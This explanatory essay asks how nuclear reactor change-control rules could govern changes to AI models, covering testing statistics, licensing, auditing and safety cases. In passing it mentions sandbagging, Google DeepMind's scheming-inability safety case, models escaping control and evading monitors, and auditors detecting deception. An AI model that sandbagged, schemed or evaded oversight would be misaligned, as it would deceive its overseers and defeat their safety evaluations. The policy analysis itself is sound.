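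Suppose the model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10 per cent of attempts. If the testers allow ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If they allow one, it is 10 per cent. A developer that switched from ten attempts to one would make the model look much safer without changing it. Under the reactor criterion, the developer would need approval for the switch.

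The reactor rule's exception for results within the margin of error would be too loose for AI at present. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had such a wide margin of error that a new method could halve the estimate and still fall within it. A better rule for AI would require the developer to run both the old and new methods on the old model and report the difference. This is often practical because the developer usually still has the old model.

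### Why a "minimal" increase needs a baseline

The questions about frequency are harder. Let *h* be the chance that one action causes a particular harm and *n* the number of actions in a task. If the actions are independent, the chance that the task causes the harm is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

If *h* is one in a million, a task of 50 actions causes the harm about once in 20,000 attempts, and a task of 5,000 actions about once in 200. The risk per task rises a hundredfold just because the task is longer, whereas the industry's threshold for a minimal increase at a reactor is 10 per cent. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that this change is more than minimal, even though the value of *h* is invented.

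This shortcut isn't available for a smaller change. Suppose the developer adds a week of post-training but no tools, and the old version does something harmful in one test run in 1,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent increase in that rate, at the usual significance level, the developer would need about 1.65 million runs of each version. If each run takes three days, that is about 13,500 years of running time per version. Running many copies at once would take less time, but every run would still cost money.

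Larger differences take far fewer tests to detect. About 23,500 runs of each version would reveal a doubling from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. For a classifier that misses 5 per cent of harmful requests, about 430 requests per version would reveal a rise to 10 per cent. NEI's guidance for reactors treats a doubling as the limit for equipment malfunctions, so the developer could use that threshold for any safeguard it can test on demand, but it could not use the 10 per cent threshold for rare accidents.

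Tests measure a model's behaviour only under test conditions, no matter how many are run. Brundage and colleagues warn about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to avoid triggering a safety threshold.

Consequences raise a different problem. The reactor test compares a calculated dose with a legal limit, and an AI developer has neither number. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outside reviewers, examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It reports that the company had not defined "severe harm" in that argument, so the reviewers had to define it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. This definition could serve as a limit, but there is still no calculated harm to compare with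 it.

Comparing risk before and after a change does not work for the worst outcomes. Safety engineers usually calculate risk by combining a hazard's probability with its severity, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of human extinction or total disempowerment would appear infinite. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite risk, both before and after the change. The paper turns to the British principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A developer could apply this principle without a baseline, by asking whether a further precaution is worth its cost, but this would not identify which changes need a new review.

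The numerical limits in the nuclear standard are also open to question, and the NRC is still revising the standard that AI developers would be borrowing. In 1999, an NRC advisory committee found that the rationale for allowing a change to use up a tenth of the remaining margin "lacks sufficient justification", even though NRC staff and the industry agreed on it. According to Power Magazine, the executive order behind the NRC's 2026 proposals calls for "determinate, data-backed thresholds" in place of qualitative safety tests.

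### How AI development differs from running a reactor

The hypothetical developer's baseline is an assessment it wrote itself, whereas a reactor operator starts from a safety report that the regulator has examined. The developer's assessment also may not specify what it covers. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and guardrails. Without that information, nobody can determine whether adding a tool changes the system that was assessed. The case also covered "internal deployment", which might mean deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

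Reactor baselines have gaps too, such as the steam-flow model that San Onofre's safety report left out. But an inspector could at least establish that the description was missing.

Engineers also know more about how reactors fail than about how AI models fail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional safety arguments rely on stable designs and known failure modes, while developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The outside reviewers answered with accidents that each resulted from one accepted change and involved no stealth. In 2012, a faulty software update caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders to the market in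 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

Changes to reactors can also have unexpected effects, such as the tube vibration at San Onofre, so the difference is one of degree. Reactor engineers can usually find the cause of a failure afterwards and add it to the next analysis, but AI developers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did.

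The pace of AI development makes it hard to copy nuclear procedures directly. The NRC took a year to approve San Onofre's two narrow amendments. An AI company releasing a major model every 110 days would release three more in that time. AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* argues that nuclear power, which in many cases takes ten to twenty years to develop, cannot safely match the pace of AI. The institute is concerned that the US government is rushing reactors to supply data centres. The page draws on *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), which describes this as undermining nuclear regulation in the service of AI. The nuclear rules available to copy may therefore be ones that the demand for AI is helping to weaken.

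A reactor cannot melt down before it has fuel, so the NRC can review the design before the main danger exists. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) consider nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries they examine, but stress that AI risks emerge during development. Someone may steal a model, or it may escape control, before its release. In the hypothetical case, the risky period includes the weeks of reinforcement learning, when the model is already practising with its new tools.

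Section 50.59 partly addresses this problem, because it covers tests and experiments as well as permanent changes. The NRC's manual explains that operators should evaluate a test in advance if it would put the plant in a situation that nobody has evaluated. By analogy, the developer should answer the eight questions before the training run, which means answering them about a model that doesn't exist yet.

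The theft of a model's weights has no good nuclear parallel. Brundage and colleagues mention an employee carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Unlike stolen nuclear fuel, stolen weights can be copied any number of times, and those copies would keep running even if a regulator later suspended the model's approval and the original stopped.

Resident inspectors and public notices of proposed amendments give outsiders much better access to reactors than to AI development. Google DeepMind's reviewers had little contact with the company beyond a clarification of its main claim at the start and a chance for it to comment on a draft at the end. They could do the review only because Google DeepMind had published its argument, which few developers do in such detail.

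Access does not guarantee scrutiny, however, as San Onofre showed. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. Kierans and colleagues fear the same could happen with AI models that companies use internally.

### The case for approval gates

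Some people think AI companies should need permission before they train or release a powerful model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies three points at which a government could require approval: before a company trains a model, before it publishes the weights, and before it sells access. It uses American regulators of aircraft, medicines and reactors as templates.

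In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sets out gradually stricter requirements for AI companies. They would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval in advance, as scientists do for some high-risk biological experiments. Regulators could also inspect data centres and refuse to authorise a release. Belfield argues that the extra burden would be small, because companies already plan such expensive runs carefully and assess their risks.

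The best argument for a gate is that some mistakes, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, are irreversible, so an audit that finds the problem a month later comes too late. Belfield adds that AI development is unusually easy to supervise because it needs huge data centres and scarce chips. Many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

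This second point depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress, and Belfield accepts that the proposals would be much less compelling otherwise. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when developers improved models mainly by enlarging the initial training run, regulators could track the resources and roughly predict the result. Kaplan's account of recent progress at Anthropic suggests that this link has weakened. In the hypothetical case, a gate at release would catch a change that a gate based on the size of a training run might miss.

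Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that approval regulation works best when the regulator can define the product and has some idea of its possible harms. AI developers struggle to define the product, and the harms involve Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can assign reliable probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell warn against applying approval regulation simplistically, which leaves room for a version designed around these problems. Advocates can also reply that uncertainty about a severe and irreversible harm is a reason to review before proceeding.

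### The case for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. In its example, the rules would cover a company that spent, or planned to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. The rules could then apply to everything the company does that creates risk, including how it guards its research secrets and vets its staff.

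Ball and Ramakrishnan's strongest argument is that many dangers do not come from any single model. A company might have a highly autonomous model with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker one with a great deal. Each could pass its own assessment even though the two together posed a serious threat. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where one failed process can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

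They also see a perverse incentive in any law that applies only once a model shows dangerous properties, because a developer could avoid the law by not looking for those properties. The adapted reactor test has the same weakness, since a developer that considers fewer possible accidents will find fewer new ones.

A spending threshold exempts small firms and is easy for an outsider to check. But it might miss a small firm that produces a dangerous model cheaply, especially if better algorithms keep reducing the cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers may need to revise the threshold, but expect them to revise it less often than one based on models, because companies change more slowly than their products.

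A company-level rule still has to specify when a new review is due. The law might cover the hypothetical developer all year, but somebody must decide whether three days of unsupervised work invalidates the last assessment. Company-level coverage is therefore compatible with a change test, and Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for some requirements on models within a broader regime.

Another proposal would let the industry write rules under government supervision. Lawfare reported in 2026 that the executive branch was considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Its rules would be legally binding on all frontier developers, who could appeal first to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the companies would control such a body or that it would stifle them. Supporters want to design its governance to prevent both. Such a body could at least update a definition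 of "material change" faster than a legislature.

### The case against licensing and the nuclear comparison

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against licences in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was among the best models. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, and that governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in about eight and a half years. Licensing would help for a while, but eventually too many people could afford to train the model.

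Kapoor and Narayanan also feared that licensing would entrench the largest companies. If thousands of applications depended on the same few models, one security flaw could affect them all. Licensed companies could also dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the usual reply that a high compute threshold automatically exempts smaller developers, since the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. This answers the worry about start-ups better than the worry about power. A rule that covers only five companies may still make those five harder to challenge, particularly if a sixth has to wait a year for its first approval. The two objections are also in some tension, since a licence that nobody can enforce would do little to keep competitors out, though it could burden honest competitors while missing dishonest ones.

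Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) questions the value of a single powerful AI regulator, which might duplicate or contradict existing agencies. It favors reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight, because these would let officials learn about risks without many more staff. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha et al., 2024) assesses disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and also cautions against rushing into heavy regulation. Incident reports are a good way to discover that an old assessment was wrong, but someone may already have been harmed by then.

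Other critics reject the nuclear comparison itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The critics it discusses point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely in private hands, and that experts disagree about its risks. Much of this criticism concerns comparisons with weapons and has less force against a comparison with civilian reactors, which private companies run commercially.

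Hatz replies that the differences can make a comparison useful. If a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, we can learn from the reasons. In the adapted test, for example, the questions about frequency fail because there is no baseline, and a developer or regulator can then ask how to create one. The critics are right, however, that the word "nuclear" can give a proposal more authority than it deserves, since a government could require eight written answers and still learn very little.

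### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published a proposal for keeping outside reviews up to date without requiring a licence. Independent auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal models, security and decision-making. Ball and Ramakrishnan contributed to the paper, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

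The timing of each review would depend on how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would closely examine safety culture and the board's oversight once or twice a year. A training run, further post-training, a release or a serious incident could trigger a separate review. Monitoring software would alert people when a system's settings or its behaviour towards customers departed from the certified state.

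A certificate would list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, its safeguard configuration and how the company deploys it. If one of these changed materially, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed the change. The hypothetical developer has changed all three, so its certificate would lapse before the first three-day task began. Companies would warn auditors of planned changes, and auditors would try not to overreact to trivial ones.

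Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor takes on trust:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the company's own statements, with limited testing | $300,000 to $600,000 for a few weeks to a few months |
| 2 | Mainly direct evidence, including a check that the tested model is the one in use | $1 million or more for several months |
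| 3 | Full access and continuous monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Methods that would expose even determined deception | Several million dollars a year |

They call these figures very uncertain. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third looked at least very difficult when they wrote, and the fourth looked infeasible.

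Audit costs are small for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a model. A developer that released a major model every 110 days and paid for a first-level audit each time would spend about $1 million to $2 million a year on audits. Time is the greater problem, because a second-level audit that began at release and took 90 days would finish only 20 days before the next model appeared. Auditors would have to start during training or remain in the company permanently. Brundage and colleagues suggest embedded auditors for the highest levels and cite American nuclear plants as a precedent.

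The weakest part of the proposal is the trigger for a new certificate. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on what it should be, including how much a model's capabilities must change. Aviation regulators and information security auditors already tie approvals to continuing conditions, but AI systems change more often and their behaviour can shift gradually. A digital fingerprint of the weights would reveal every change to them, however trivial, but would miss a new tool or a disabled classifier, which leave the weights unchanged. Brundage and colleagues report little research on whether outsiders could reliably detect changes of that kind.

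The eight questions could fill part of this gap. A certificate might lapse automatically if the developer adds a type of tool the audit did not cover, removes a human check or alters a limit on a barrier. An auditor could verify these changes without measuring capability. Gradual improvement from post-training would still need a threshold. Gomez and colleagues find that audits of models, whose conclusions go out of date fastest, also cost more than audits of governance. They suggest auditing several layers of a company, so that an audit of one layer may reveal a failure in another.

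### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case can make the baseline easier to update. The safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them and the arguments connecting the two. The main claim might be that the coding model cannot cause serious harm to outside computers. One supporting claim would be that the model has no internet access, with the environment's settings as evidence. Another would be that a person approves every command.

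When the developer adds a browser and drops the approvals, both supporting claims become false. The main claim then has no support until somebody finds a new argument, perhaps that the monitoring program stops harmful actions in time. The developer can see which part of the reasoning has failed and focus its tests there, and nobody has to decide whether the increase in risk is "minimal".

Lee and colleagues propose a reusable pattern for safety cases of systems that keep changing. Software would link claims to current test results and monitoring data, and each round of design or testing would update the case. A separate tool would help government bodies or accredited outsiders check it, and a registry would store the approved versions so that overseers could trace changes. Zhu's study of safety frameworks found that readers often could not reconstruct a revision, a problem the registry would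 address. Lee and colleagues tried their approach on a government system for evaluating tenders, which is a much easier case than a frontier model.

Some evidence will always be hard to keep current. Many organisations build products on another company's model, and Lee and colleagues note that the supplier may update it without notice. The safety case would then describe a system that no longer exists. The safety case's owner could require notice of updates in the contract, or run a fixed set of tests every day and treat an unexpected result as a sign of change.

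Comparing each version only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Without an absolute standard, developers may argue that a system is no worse than the one before it. Suppose the tests cannot detect an increase in risk of less than 5 per cent. Ten successive updates could each pass and still leave the system nearly 63 per cent riskier than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The safety case should therefore compare each new version with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor.

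The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case recommend that developers state in a safety case what behaviour would make it invalid, so that staff know what to look for between tests. Under the company's policy, if a model stays below an alert threshold, staff assume that models developed before the next regular test will also stay below the dangerous level. But the company is working to improve some of the abilities it tests for, such as a model's awareness of its situation, because they make its products more useful.

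Automatic updating could also make a bad safety case look current. Software can replace an old test score with a new one, but it may not detect that the test is no longer relevant to what the model does. An AI company could update its safety case every hour and make it available to all employees without anyone having read the whole argument.
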